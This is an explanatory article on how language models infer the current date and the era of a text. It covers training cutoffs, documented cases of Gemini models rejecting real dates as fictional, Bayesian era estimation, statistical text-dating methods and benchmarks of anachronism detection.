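# How language models infer what era they are in from words and style

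## What it means for a language model to place itself in time

A large language model is a program that continues text. It has no clock, so it can work out dates only from the text it was trained on and the text it is continuing. Models still date documents from their wording, treat some year as the present, and sometimes write in the style of a much earlier period. Linguists and historians care about this because they want to use models to study the past. AI safety researchers care because it bears on how much a model can infer about its own circumstances.

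In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had early access to Gemini 3, then Google's newest model. He told it that the year was 2025, and it rejected the date. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review of the model, quotes his account. He gave it articles and images from that year, and it replied that he had faked them with generative AI. It listed "dead giveaways" in real Wikipedia entries and criticized the thumbnails in his image searches. Karpathy then noticed that he had left the search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model looked things up and accepted the date. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* points to the model's pre-training data, which ran only through 2024. Karpathy also suspected that his early version came with out-of-date instructions.

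### Where a model's dates come from

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it picks a likely one, appends it and repeats the process. After "New Orleans is in", for example, a good model gives a high probability to "Louisiana" and a very low one to "banana" (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). During pre-training, developers show the model the beginning of a real passage and adjust its parameters slightly so that the true next token becomes more probable, and they repeat this across a large part of the internet. A model with only this training is called a base model. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It includes supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) and training on people's ratings of the model's own answers.

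The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2023 for Claude Opus 3 and January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. People use a model for months or years after its cutoff, so developers often give it a stated date, meaning a date in its prompt or in its system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's own apps start every conversation with a system prompt, but the published prompts don't apply to programmers who call the model directly. In that case, the model has a stated date only if the programmers supply one.

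A model's training cutoff is less sharp than a single date suggests. In April 2026, the software developer Simon Willison noted that the prompt for Claude 4.6 had to include the fact that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on January 20, 2025. Without that line, according to Willison, the model's answers would contradict this. Yet Anthropic puts the cutoff of both Claude 4.6 models in August 2025, seven months after the inauguration. The training data from those months was apparently too sparse to outweigh years of earlier text.

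A language model can misjudge the current date even when its prompt states it. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Alice Blair describes asking Gemini 3 to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent AI news. The system prompt correctly gave the date as November 18, 2025. The model's reasoning treated that date as being in the future and the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario".

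### Three judgments that are easy to confuse

Cases like these mix up three things. The text date is when the text that the model is reading was written. The model's present is the current year as implied by the model's behaviour. The viewpoint is the period from which the model should speak, and it depends on the task. A character in a novel set in 1914 should know nothing of 1915, but a historian writing about 1914 should.

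A model can read the date on a text correctly and still be wrong about the current date. The forum post *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* describes an exchange from April 2025, in which a user was working on a script with Gemini 2.5. The model's reasoning included a remark that the 2025 dates in the material were "far in the future", probably because of a faulty system clock. When the user asked what day it thought it was, the model apologised for its complete error but then wrote that "April 3rd, 2025 is indeed only about a year from now", still treating 2024 as the present.

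A model can answer from the right point in time while being wrong about what the present is. Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) gives several examples from Gemini 3 Pro with search switched on. In one, Kaufman asked about the vice president hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show* from the White House. The model found the news reports, but in its reasoning it described them as "almost certainly simulated" and treated the stated date of February 12, 2026 as further evidence of a simulation. It still decided to answer from the reports as "current reality". Kaufman found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, after using a lot of time and tokens treating the world as hypothetical. Someone who saw only the answers would have had little reason to suspect this mistake.

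Models fail in the opposite way when historians ask them to speak from the past. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) prompted models to answer questions as people of the early twentieth century would. Depending on the model, up to 20% of the answers contained disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that ...". These answers get the date right, but only someone looking back from a later time can say "not yet". Fine-tuning can shift a model's viewpoint much further than prompting can, sometimes with very little text from the period.

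A model that confuses the present with its training cutoff can wrongly deny recent events. Hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. "That didn't happen," ChatGPT answered. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reproduces another answer, which described Maduro as still in office "as of late 2025". Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* reports that *Wired* called such output "expected behavior", given the models' training cutoffs. The cutoff explains why a model has no record of the raid, but not why it would flatly deny it, because a model that placed the present after its cutoff would have to allow that something had happened in between.

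Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tries to separate the current date from the date the model's knowledge ends. The prompt puts the end of the model's reliable knowledge at the end of June 2026 and has a slot for the current date and time. It instructs the model to answer "the way a highly informed individual in Jun 2026 would" when talking to someone from the date in the slot, and neither to confirm nor deny events after that month that it cannot check.

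### Kinds of era cue

Without a stated date, a model has to rely on era cues, which are features of a text that make some dates of writing more likely than others. One passage that Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-4o, about film projection and taken from a 1913 book, is full of these cues. Most of the examples here come from their study.

| Kind of cue | Example |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "cinematographs", for film projectors |
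| Word sense | "scintillation", for the flicker on a cinema screen |
| Spelling | "to-day", with a hyphen |
| Syntax | "Thus is obtained a practical combination", with the verb ahead of its subject |
| Register | "A word now about", a lecturer's aside to the reader |
| Named facts | an encyclopedia entry that puts Alsace in Germany |
| Format | "(p. 4)" in the running text, a cross-reference that belongs to a printed book |

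A named fact can set a firm earliest date for a text, since nobody reported GPT-5's test scores before GPT-5 existed. It can't set a latest date, because people keep mentioning old facts. What a writer doesn't know can help set the latest date. Underwood and colleagues mention that a 1913 description of sunrise on the Moon is full of colour because no one had yet seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere, and that writers of the period often explained beri-beri, now known to be a nutritional deficiency, as a fungal disease.

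Wording rarely rules out a date, but it can make one more or less likely. Sometimes it is better evidence of place than of date, as with "economised" and "colours" in the 1913 passage, which are British rather than American spellings.

### Why predicting text means estimating its era

Much of what a model reads carries no date, and the model still has to guess the next word. Write $x$ for the text so far and $e$ for an era. Then

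$$P(\text{next word} \mid x) = \sum_e P(e \mid x)\, P(\text{next word} \mid x, e)$$

For each era, the equation multiplies the probability that the text comes from that era by the probability that a writer of that era would continue with this word, then adds up the results. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same equation with "concept" in place of "era". In that paper, a concept is a hidden property of a whole document, such as being a Wikipedia biography, that shapes every sentence in it.

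Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tenth of the training text comes from the 1930s and the rest from the 2010s. A letter breaks off at "after supper we all sat round the". Writers of the 1930s continue with "wireless" 30% of the time, and writers of the 2010s 0.1% of the time. Without other evidence, the probability of "wireless" is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 3%. If the letter also had "to-day" a line earlier, and that spelling is fifty times as common in the 1930s as in the 2010s, then by Bayes' rule the odds on the 1930s rise from 1:9 to 50:9, or a probability of about 85%. The probability of "wireless" then rises to about 25%.

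A model that ignored the era would give "wireless" a probability of 3% whether or not it had seen "to-day". Pre-training penalises a model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true word, so each time a letter containing "to-day" continues with "wireless", the penalty is about three bits higher for the model that ignores the cue. These differences add up over a whole training set, so training favours anything inside the network that functions as $P(e \mid x)$, even though dating the text is not part of the training objective.

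Weak cues also add up within a single text. Xie and colleagues proved that, as a prompt grows longer, the weight on each wrong concept shrinks towards zero relative to the right one, provided that the concepts differ enough to outweigh the effect of the prompt's unusual format, which strings together unrelated examples. The proof assumes a model that fits its training distribution exactly. In their experiments on a small artificial dataset, both transformers, the design behind current language models, and an older kind of network picked up the hidden concept. But era cues in real text can overlap. A writer who hyphenates "to-day" probably hyphenates "to-morrow" too, so the second hyphen adds less evidence than the first.

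The formula may also explain why Gemini has trouble placing itself in the present. Anything in the training data about years after the cutoff was written before those years came, so it is a forecast, a plan or fiction. Compared with that data, a page dated 2026 that describes the events of 2026 as fact looks like a story. This explanation is conjecture in Gemini's case, but it fits the phrase "alternate reality or satire" that Kaufman found in the model's reasoning about ordinary news pages.

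### Estimating an era and believing a date

None of this shows that a model holds a belief about the date. The formula is an identity, true of any consistent set of probabilities over texts and eras, so good predictions alone don't show whether a network computes the terms on the right-hand side. Real models also depart from the ideal. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a test by Falck and colleagues (2024) of the martingale property, which holds if a model's predictions stay the same on average after it draws further data from them and reads that data. Any Bayesian learner has this property when the order of the data doesn't matter, but the language models that Falck and colleagues tested on synthetic data lacked it.

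The estimate is also of the era of the text, $e$ in the formula, rather than of when the model is running, which pre-training does not reward it for knowing. Halfway through a letter from 1850, a good predictor should put nearly all its weight on the middle of the nineteenth century, but it would be strange to conclude that the model places itself in that period. The field's technical term "belief state" makes this distinction easy to miss. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as a summary of the text so far that predicts the rest as well as the full text would. For the letter, that summary would have to include the era wherever it affects the words to come, just as it would include the topic.

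Herrmann and Levinstein set stricter conditions for calling a representation inside a model belief-like. It should be accurate, cohere with the model's other representations, work the same way across subjects, and be used by the model to produce its output. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree. They are also unpersuaded by the argument that a model can't have beliefs if it merely predicts sequences. They point out that evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans track the truth some of the time as a by-product.

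The question is left to experiments, which disagree somewhat. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gave models 16 different prompts in each of several settings, including screening for kidney disease and the bluffing game Werewolf. For the most capable models, a single hidden number could reconstruct the responses with a score above 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) held models to a stricter formal standard and found little exact coherence. Neither paper was about the date, but *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested it on open-weight models and found poor coherence. Stating a date often changed the year a model gave when asked, but for most models it seldom changed the year their verb tenses implied.

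## How models date a text from its words and style

Before large language models existed, computational linguists were already estimating when texts were written, because archives hold many undated documents. They call this task text dating. Their results give a rough idea of how much a language model could infer about a passage's date from its wording alone.

### Counting words and measuring sentences

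The simplest method compares a text with the usual vocabulary of each period. Kumar and Lease (2012), in *Dating Texts without Explicit Temporal Cues*, cut the timeline into slices and used the word frequencies of each slice to decide where a new document belonged. One way to score a slice $e$ is by how probable it makes the document's words:

$$\text{score}(e) = \sum_w n_w \log P(w \mid e)$$

Here $n_w$ is the number of times the word $w$ occurs in the document, and $P(w \mid e)$ is that word's share of all the words in slice $e$. A word missing from a slice's sample would have zero probability and rule out the whole slice, so Kumar and Lease smoothed the counts to give unseen words a small probability.

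The best model in one study estimated the midpoint of people's lives from their Wikipedia biographies with a median error of 22 years, over a range from 3800 B.C. to the present. But volunteers wrote all of those biographies in the twenty-first century, so the words that indicated the dates must have been about the subject (a chariot or a railway, say) and not about how people wrote at the time. Many accuracy figures combine two different tasks, dating a text's subject and dating its language.

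Other systems counted n-grams, which are runs of several words or characters, to pick up phrases and spellings as well as single words. *Shamela* (2016), a study of a large Arabic corpus, built statistical language models for each century from about 4,500 dated texts and used them to rank the possible centuries for about 900 others. The ranking was meant to help people who would then check the texts by hand. The method often misdated texts to the same two periods.

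Pinto, Pinho and Pratas (2025), in *Decoding the Past*, also measured style directly. They reduced each book to a list of numbers, such as average sentence length, vocabulary diversity, punctuation density and how well the text compresses. They also measured the average distance between successive uses of each of 17 function words, such as "on", "of" and "the". From these measurements, a classifier made of decision trees picked the right century out of five for 76.7% of the books and the right decade out of 43 for 26.1%, compared with 20% and 2.3% for random guessing. The right century was among the classifier's top two choices for 96.0% of the books.

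The paper gives average errors of 27 years for the century task and 30 years for the decade task. The 27-year figure measures error in whole centuries, so a book from 1799 counts as 100 years out if the classifier puts it in the next century, and any book placed in the right century counts as zero years out. An average of 27 years therefore means that the classifier put about a quarter of the books in the wrong century, nearly always a neighbouring one.

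### A worked example with three cues

All of these methods have to combine many weak cues into one estimate. Changes in word sense are a useful cue because they can date the use of a word that has been in the language for centuries. Alhathloul and Ahmad (2026), in *Automatic Classification of Arabic Literature into Historical Eras*, trace the Arabic word *adab* from its pre-Islamic meaning, an invitation to a meal, to its modern meaning, literature. For English, *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2025) lists when some familiar senses first appeared, including 1882 for a "dead" telephone and 1936 for "thing" in "it's not my thing".

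Take an undated letter that could come from the 1930s or the 1960s, with even odds before anyone reads it. It contains "to-day" with a hyphen, it calls a party "gay" in the old sense of lively, and it says that dancing is "not my thing". Suppose that these cues turn up in letters at the following rates, which are invented:

| Cue | 1930s letters | 1960s letters | Likelihood ratio, 1930s to 1960s |
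|---|---|---|---|
| "to-day" | 60% | 6% | 10 to 1 |
| "gay" for lively | 50% | 10% | 5 to 1 |
| "not my thing" | 0.1% | 2% | 1 to 20 |

If the cues are independent within each decade, Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by each ratio in turn:

$$\frac{P(\text{1930s} \mid \text{cues})}{P(\text{1960s} \mid \text{cues})} = \frac{1}{1} \times \frac{10}{1} \times \frac{5}{1} \times \frac{1}{20} = 2.5$$

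Odds of 2.5 to 1 make the 1930s about 71% likely.

But the cues probably aren't independent. Suppose that in the 1960s, the only people who write "to-day" are among the tenth of writers who formed their habits before the war. Of these older writers, 60% write "to-day" and half call a party "gay", the same shares as in the 1930s, but they pick up new idioms at the same rate as everyone else. All the percentages in the table stay the same. Once the letter has "to-day" in it, however, its writer is either someone in the 1930s or one of these older people in the 1960s, and both are equally likely to write "gay". The ratio for "gay" is therefore 1 to 1 instead of 5 to 1, and the odds become 10 × 1 × 1/20, or 1 to 2, which makes the 1930s only 33% likely.

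More cues of the same kind make the naive answer worse. Suppose the letter also has "to-morrow" and "to-night", each of which would favour the 1930s by 10 to 1 on its own. Multiplying them in gives odds of 250 to 1, or more than 99% for the 1930s. But if people who hyphenate one of these words hyphenate all of them, the correct figure is still 33%.

The word-count score above has this flaw too, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, and a long document repeats the same few habits thousands of times. A neural network can do better because it reads the cues together and can learn which ones overlap, but only from texts where they do, such as letters by elderly people who kept older writing habits.

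### Two networks trained to date prose

Underwood and colleagues needed a way to date texts automatically for their study of whether models can write like people of the early twentieth century. They took RoBERTa, a fairly small language model that reads a whole passage at once instead of predicting it word by word, and fine-tuned it on part of the Corpus of Historical American English, covering 1810 to 2009. During fine-tuning, the network turns a passage into a list of numbers, and a final layer turns those numbers into a date. The training procedure then adjusts the whole network to reduce the difference between that date and the true one, without anyone specifying which words matter. Underwood and colleagues think their model probably relied on coarse stylistic evidence, and its estimates for real books from 1905 to 1914 varied widely.

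Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took more care in building the judge, a network that dates passages, for *Chronologic*, their test of how well models represent the years 1831 to 1930. They sampled 66,000 passages, 2,000 from each decade between the 1700s and the 2020s, from 4,325 texts by human writers. They never put the same author in both the training and test data, because the network could then date a passage by recognizing who wrote it.

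This judge is a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a later relative of RoBERTa, and it takes up to 256 tokens of text. It outputs a probability for each of 36 ten-year bins from 1680 to 2040. Ordinary classification training sets the target to 1 for the true bin and 0 for all others, so it penalises a guess one decade out as much as a guess two centuries out. Underwood and colleagues instead trained the network to match a bell curve centred on the true year, with a standard deviation of 15 years. For a passage from 1883, the target is roughly 26% for the 1880s, 23% for the 1870s and 19% for the 1890s, with the rest spread over more distant decades.

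Because the output is a distribution, they score it with the continuous ranked probability score:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \big(F(t) - \mathbf{1}[t \ge y]\big)^2 \, dt$$

$F(t)$ is the predicted probability that the passage dates from year $t$ or earlier, $y$ is the true year, and the bracket is 1 from the true year onwards and 0 before it. If the network put all its probability on a single year, the score would be the number of years it missed by. Spreading the probability out reduces the penalty for a miss but adds a penalty for vagueness. On unseen passages from 1831 to 1930, the average score was 16.7 years. A single best guess would miss by more than that, and if the predictions were well-calibrated bell curves, the average miss would be $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or about 24 years.

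The raw estimates are also hard to interpret one at a time. If the judge puts an imitation of 1880 at 1907, the imitation may be bad, or the judge may do the same to real prose from 1880. So Underwood and colleagues rank each passage's error among the errors for real passages of similar length from within ten years of the target date, using a reference set of about 43,000. If a model wrote exactly like the period, its percentiles would spread evenly between 0 and 1. The benchmark's date-fidelity score measures how far they are from doing so:

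$$f = 100 \cdot \left(1 - \frac{\max(0,\, W - W_0)}{0.5 - W_0}\right)$$

$W$ is the distance between the model's percentiles and an even spread, and $W_0$ is the distance that real prose shows by chance in a sample of the same size. $W$ reaches its maximum of 0.5 when every passage lands at the same extreme. A score of 100 means that this judge can't distinguish the model's dates from those of authentic prose.

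Another recent system, *TicTac* (2025), learns a distance between a text and each period label so that the periods keep their order. In *Temporal-Aware Soft Prompt Tuning for Automatic Text Dating*, Wang, Liang and Ren (2025) try to account for words whose meaning changes over long spans of time.

### Asking a general-purpose model

Raihan and Zampieri (2026) ran the most direct test of ordinary language models in *Temporal Text Classification with Large Language Models*. They gave seven models short passages and a list of periods, and told them to answer with only the period. The passages came from three collections. Colonia holds Portuguese texts from the sixteenth to the twentieth century, with one class per century. CLMET holds British prose from 1710 to 1920, in three classes of 70 years. DTE holds texts from the magazine *The Spectator* from 1700 to 2010, in about four classes.

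The table gives macro F1 scores for models given no examples and for a conventional classifier that Raihan and Zampieri based on word frequencies. For each period, F1 combines precision (the share of the model's guesses of that period that are right) and recall (the share of that period's passages that the model identifies). Macro F1 is the average across periods, and a perfect score is 1.

| Collection | Tokens | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Word-frequency classifier |
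|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonia (Portuguese) | 10 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| | 50 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| | 100 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| CLMET (English) | 10 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| | 50 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| | 100 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| DTE (English) | 10 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| | 50 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| | 100 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

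The length of the text matters a great deal. At ten tokens, or about half a sentence, the old-fashioned classifier matched or beat every language model. At 100 tokens, the best language model was ahead on all three collections. Five worked examples in the prompt usually helped too, and with them GPT-4o scored between 0.87 and 0.96 at 100 tokens. These models are from 2024, so the results are better evidence of the effect of length than of what current models can do.

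The scores in the table are not directly comparable across languages. The Portuguese task had five classes and CLMET only three, so a similar score in Portuguese is the better result. Old spelling also helps date the Portuguese texts. The paper's eighteenth-century sample has "annos", "hum" and "meyo", where a modern writer would put "anos", "um" and "meio".

Four small open models did much worse. On ten-token passages from CLMET they scored between 0.14 and 0.18. A program that always gave the same answer would score about 0.17 if the three classes were equally common, so these models probably did little more than that. After fine-tuning on dated passages, they scored between 0.61 and 0.78 on 100-token passages from the three collections. So a small model can learn to use the cues through fine-tuning even when it can't use them from a prompt alone. Raihan and Zampieri's experiment doesn't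 settle whether fine-tuning taught the models the differences between periods or only how to report differences they could already detect.

None of this gives an error in years. Putting a novel from 1849 in the class for 1850 to 1920 lowers the score as much as putting a pamphlet from 1715 there. The number and width of the periods also strongly affect the score. Alhathloul and Ahmad trained neural networks on Arabic samples of up to 100 words and got an F1 of 0.83 for telling classical from modern Arabic, but 0.20 with fifteen one-century classes. Some of that drop occurs because guessing is harder with more classes, but most of it probably reflects how slowly written Arabic changed. An earlier study they review found that words stay in use longer in Arabic literature than in English.

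### Separating style from facts

Raihan and Zampieri don't describe removing names or dates from their passages, and they concede that the models may have seen the texts in training. Their sample prompt for CLMET, for example, uses the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*. A model that recognizes the book can recall its date without using the style.

Explicit dates are the easiest facts to remove. *Text2Time* (2023), which predicted when *New York Times* articles were published, removed publication dates from the article text because a classifier could have read the answer from them. This step leaves names and events in place. Facts tied to a year can be the best evidence of a text's date. In a 2015 competition on dating newspaper passages, one team tried four methods, including ones based on language change and word frequencies. According to Alhathloul and Ahmad, the most precise method was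 searching for facts tied to a year.

Removing names doesn't leave only style either. Most readers would date a sentence about a president shot at the theatre to 1865, even though it contains no name or date. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) measured the same problem with companies instead of dates, by masking the company names in 400 sets of news items and asking models to pick the right company out of four similar ones. Commercial models succeeded in 62% to 74% of cases, compared with 28% for guessing without reading the news. A drug approval or a store count was sometimes enough to identify the company.

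*Decoding the Past* comes closest to testing style alone. When Pinto and colleagues gave their classifier only the spacing of the 17 function words, it chose the right century for 66.6% of the books and the right decade for 21.5%. A list of new words from each period, which is much closer to a list of facts, gave only 54.2% for the century. So grammar alone carries a good deal of information about date, at least in long texts. Pinto and colleagues favoured texts of more than a megabyte, which is a long book, whereas a passage of 100 tokens might contain "on" only once, leaving no spacing to measure.

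Scanning errors may explain part of this result. The books were machine-read scans, and old print is harder to scan. When the software misreads an "on", the distance between the remaining ones goes up, so the classifier could be picking up the age of the printed page instead of the writing style. Some other "style" features have similar problems. For example, the share of digits in a text was one of the two most useful measures of structure, but digits include dates and page numbers.

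For short passages, pairs of sentences that state the same fact give better evidence. Underwood and colleagues contrast a sentence from an 1888 medical textbook, "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular ...", with a modern model's answer that begins "The primary driver of blood flow". A writer in 1888 could have used every word of the modern version, but nineteenth-century authors wrote "real cause" far more often than later ones did, and hardly anyone wrote "primary driver" until the 1960s. Underwood and colleagues' questions set both the topic and the target date, yet the DeBERTa judge dated GPT-4o's answers an average of 79 years too late, which is hard to explain without differences in wording. Systematically testing language models on the same facts, reworded for several periods, would show how well they themselves can date a passage by style.

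### Texts with more than one date

Many dating errors come from texts whose words and publication date belong to different periods. Reprints are the simplest case. Pinto and colleagues warn that some dates in Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, are those of a later edition. The *ICDAR 2025 Competition on Automatic Classification of Literary Epochs* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by defining the target as the date of first publication, but someone still has to find that date for each book.

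Researchers increasingly use language models to date texts. *Filling the Temporal Void* (2025) used them together with the open web, Wikipedia, a library catalogue and the books themselves to estimate missing publication years for Project Gutenberg, and published a set of 53,774 dated books. The study that listed the word senses also got publication dates by prompting a model. This is practical, but if a researcher uses such dates to test another language model, both models may have learned the same wrong date from the same web page.

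Old language in a newer text makes a model's estimate of its date too early. Some of this language comes from quotation. In a sermon full of verses from the King James Bible, for example, much of the language is centuries older than the sermon. Historical novelists choose old words on purpose, and poetry, law and liturgy keep old forms.

When Pinto and colleagues moved their classifier from general historical texts to literary texts from Project Gutenberg, its accuracy fell from 76.7% to 51.4% for centuries and from 26.1% to 6.7% for decades. They attribute the drop to the archaic and formal language of literature. Wrong dates in the collection may also have contributed by causing some correct predictions to be counted as errors.

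Modernised spelling shifts the estimate later. An editor who changes "to-day" to "today" or "annos" to "anos" removes some of the strongest cues in a short passage but leaves the word order and vocabulary unchanged. The text then has cues from two periods. Multiplying the cues as if they were independent, as in the letter example, would count each modern spelling as new evidence for a late date, even though one editor made all the changes.

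Some of these cases aren't errors for a model that only predicts the next word. If a 1995 paperback reprints a novel from 1813, the next sentence will be in the prose of 1813, so 1813 is the more useful estimate.

### How well people do it

People find this hard too. Underwood and colleagues asked three experts to read 120 model-written answers each and decide whether a writer of 1914 could plausibly have produced them. After a round of practice, the experts agreed 79.4% of the time. But they judged about two answers plausible for every one they rejected, and random guesses in that proportion would agree about 56% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for full agreement, was 0.554. The experts described the task as difficult and often had to look things up.

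Comparing two passages is only somewhat easier than judging one. To check the scoring in *Chronologic*, six readers chose the better answer from pairs of model answers. Two readers of the same pair agreed in 66.7% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance, although Underwood and colleagues had deliberately included many close pairs. Neither study asked people to name a year, so there is no human figure to compare with the DeBERTa judge's 16.7.

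## How well models notice things that do not belong in a period

An anachronism is something in a text that could not have existed or been known when the text is set or claims to have been written. A model detects one by looking for cues that conflict with a given period, whereas it dates a text by inferring the period from the cues. The ability to notice such conflicts would also let a model correct its first guess about a text's date.

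### Facts, words and attitudes

A factual anachronism puts together two things that never existed at the same time, such as Abraham Lincoln and the telephone. To catch it, a reader has to know when each existed, then do simple arithmetic to check whether the two periods overlap. Lincoln died in 1865 and the telephone dates from 1876, so they don't.

A lexical anachronism is a word placed in a period before it existed or had the intended meaning. "Pound" is a very old word, but the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s first record of a pound for towed cars is from 1970. The reader therefore has to work out which sense the writer means and know when it appeared. The reader also has to consider who is speaking, because in a historical novel the dialogue should fit the setting, but the narrator can use the author's own language.

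An anachronism of style or attitude can occur even when every fact and word is right for the date. In *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues asked models what a US Army engineer writing in 1861 would say about whether rifled guns would replace smooth-bore guns in coastal forts. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote that rifled guns were "destined to eventually supersede" the others. The benchmark's editors marked this answer wrong, partly because it "knows too much about the future". The idea was available in 1861, since the engineer's own text raises the question in almost the same words, but the model's answer was too certain. To notice this kind of error, a reader needs a sense of what people at the time thought likely, because there is no date to look up.

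### Tests with facts

Nearly all the tests concern facts. An early one was a task in BIG-bench, a large collection of language model tests from the early 2020s. One item has a soldier at the battle of Iwo Jima speaking into an iPhone. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) gives scores for six sizes of DeepMind's model Gopher, all between 48% and 56%, where guessing would get 50%. Papers With Code 2's leaderboard *Word Sense Disambiguation on BIG-bench (Anachronisms)* lists 69.1% for DeepMind's next model, Chinchilla, 12.7 points better than the largest Gopher. According to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Chinchilla's average gain across BIG-bench was 10.7 points, so it probably hadn't learned anything special about anachronisms. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) sorted 38 tasks into two levels of difficulty and put this one in the easier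 group.

Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, ran a more controlled test. They wanted to know whether models understand dates well enough to follow a common instruction in finance research, which is to forecast using only information from before some date. They gave GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, statements about US presidents, such as "George Washington joined a Zoom call while president", and asked whether each was possible.

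The researchers collected 12 to 15 activities, each with a first possible year, and counted a statement that a president did one of them as possible if the president was still in office in that year or later. They dropped any president who served between a technology's invention and its first use in the White House, because the right answer would be debatable. This removed many of the close calls, so the scores describe performance on fairly clear cases. The statements came in batches of 6, 10 or 20, in which all, half or none were possible. The model had to answer without giving an explanation.

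Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman report accuracy ranging from 95.0% to 99.8%, but their table also contains 93.2% and 90.8%, both for batches of ten. All the batch-of-ten results look doubtful because they exactly match those for batches of ten in a different test later in the paper, so one set is probably a copying error. Without the batches of ten, accuracy ranged from 98.2% to 99.8%, and going from six statements to twenty lowered it by about one percentage point.

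GPT-4.1 wrongly answered that Zachary Taylor and Millard Fillmore could not have appeared in a photograph while president. One of the examples in the prompt gave "Possible" as the answer for a photograph of James K. Polk, Taylor's immediate predecessor. A model that reasoned from dates could have worked out both answers from that example alone. GPT-4.1 also wrongly accepted that Barack Obama and George W. Bush could have used generative AI in office.

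GPT-4.1 may have been right in one answer that Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman list as a mistake. It denied that Ulysses S. Grant could have used the White House telephone. Grant left office in 1877, and they themselves say the White House had no telephone until 1879.

### Several lifetimes at once

In a harder version, GPT-4.1 had to decide whether two, three or four presidents were all alive at the same time. If president $i$ was born in year $b_i$ and died in year $d_i$, they were when

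$$\max_i b_i \le \min_i d_i$$

A group of people passes the test if all of them were alive at the same time, meaning that the last to be born was born before the first died. Thomas Jefferson, Abraham Lincoln and Ulysses Grant pass because Grant was born last, in 1822, and Jefferson died first, in 1826. Adding Chester Arthur, who was born in 1829, makes the group fail. The table shows accuracy for batches of six questions.

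| Presidents per group | All groups overlapped | No groups overlapped | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.6% | 94.4% | 95.0% |
| 3 | 79.7% | 92.9% | 91.0% |
| 4 | 62.4% | 95.5% | 85.4% |

Batches of ten gave similar results, so the number of presidents in a question mattered much more than the number of questions.

Almost all of the decline comes from groups that did overlap. With four presidents, GPT-4.1 wrongly answered "no" for more than a third of those groups, but it seldom answered "yes" for groups that didn't overlap. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman take this to mean that the model is good at recognizing when an overlap is impossible and less reliable at confirming when one is possible. But a model that leans towards "no" whenever a question gets complicated would produce the same pattern, so GPT-4.1's 95.5% on groups that didn't overlap is weak evidence that it is good at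 finding anachronisms.

Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman ran the anachronism tests only on GPT-4.1, which doesn't write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so the tests don't show whether more reasoning would help. They tried reasoning models on a related task, sorting presidents by date. GPT-4.1 put ten presidents in the right order in 36% of trials and never got a list of 30 or more exactly right. GPT-5 at medium or high reasoning effort and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking sorted every list perfectly, including the full list of 43. With reasoning off or at a minimum, the same two models did about as badly as GPT-4.1.

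Reasoning very probably also helps models check whether lifetimes overlap, because that takes similar steps of recalling the dates, writing them down and comparing them. An exchange from an abandoned version of the test also suggests this. GPT-4.1 was asked whether Rutherford B. Hayes could have exchanged a letter with Dwight Eisenhower, who was two when Hayes died. It first answered that they couldn't have met, then noted that their lives overlapped from 1890 to 1893 and changed its answer to "chronologically possible", though implausible.

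### Words and attitudes have few tests

The high scores above are weak evidence of how well models notice anachronistic wording. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* comes closest to testing this. The researchers took example sentences from the *Oxford English Dictionary*, removed the last word and looked at each model's 100 most probable completions. They compared small models, each trained from scratch on 10 million tokens of text from one period, with versions of Llama 3 8B, a modern model, fine-tuned on the same text.

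In one test sentence that the models had to complete, police tow a car to a car "pound". The Llama model fine-tuned on text from 1750 to 1820 ranked "pound" first, although this sense dates from 1970. The model trained from scratch on text from the same years did not rank it in its top 100. Fine-tuned models completed too many sentences with senses from after their period, even after the researchers corrected for how well the models completed sentences with older senses.

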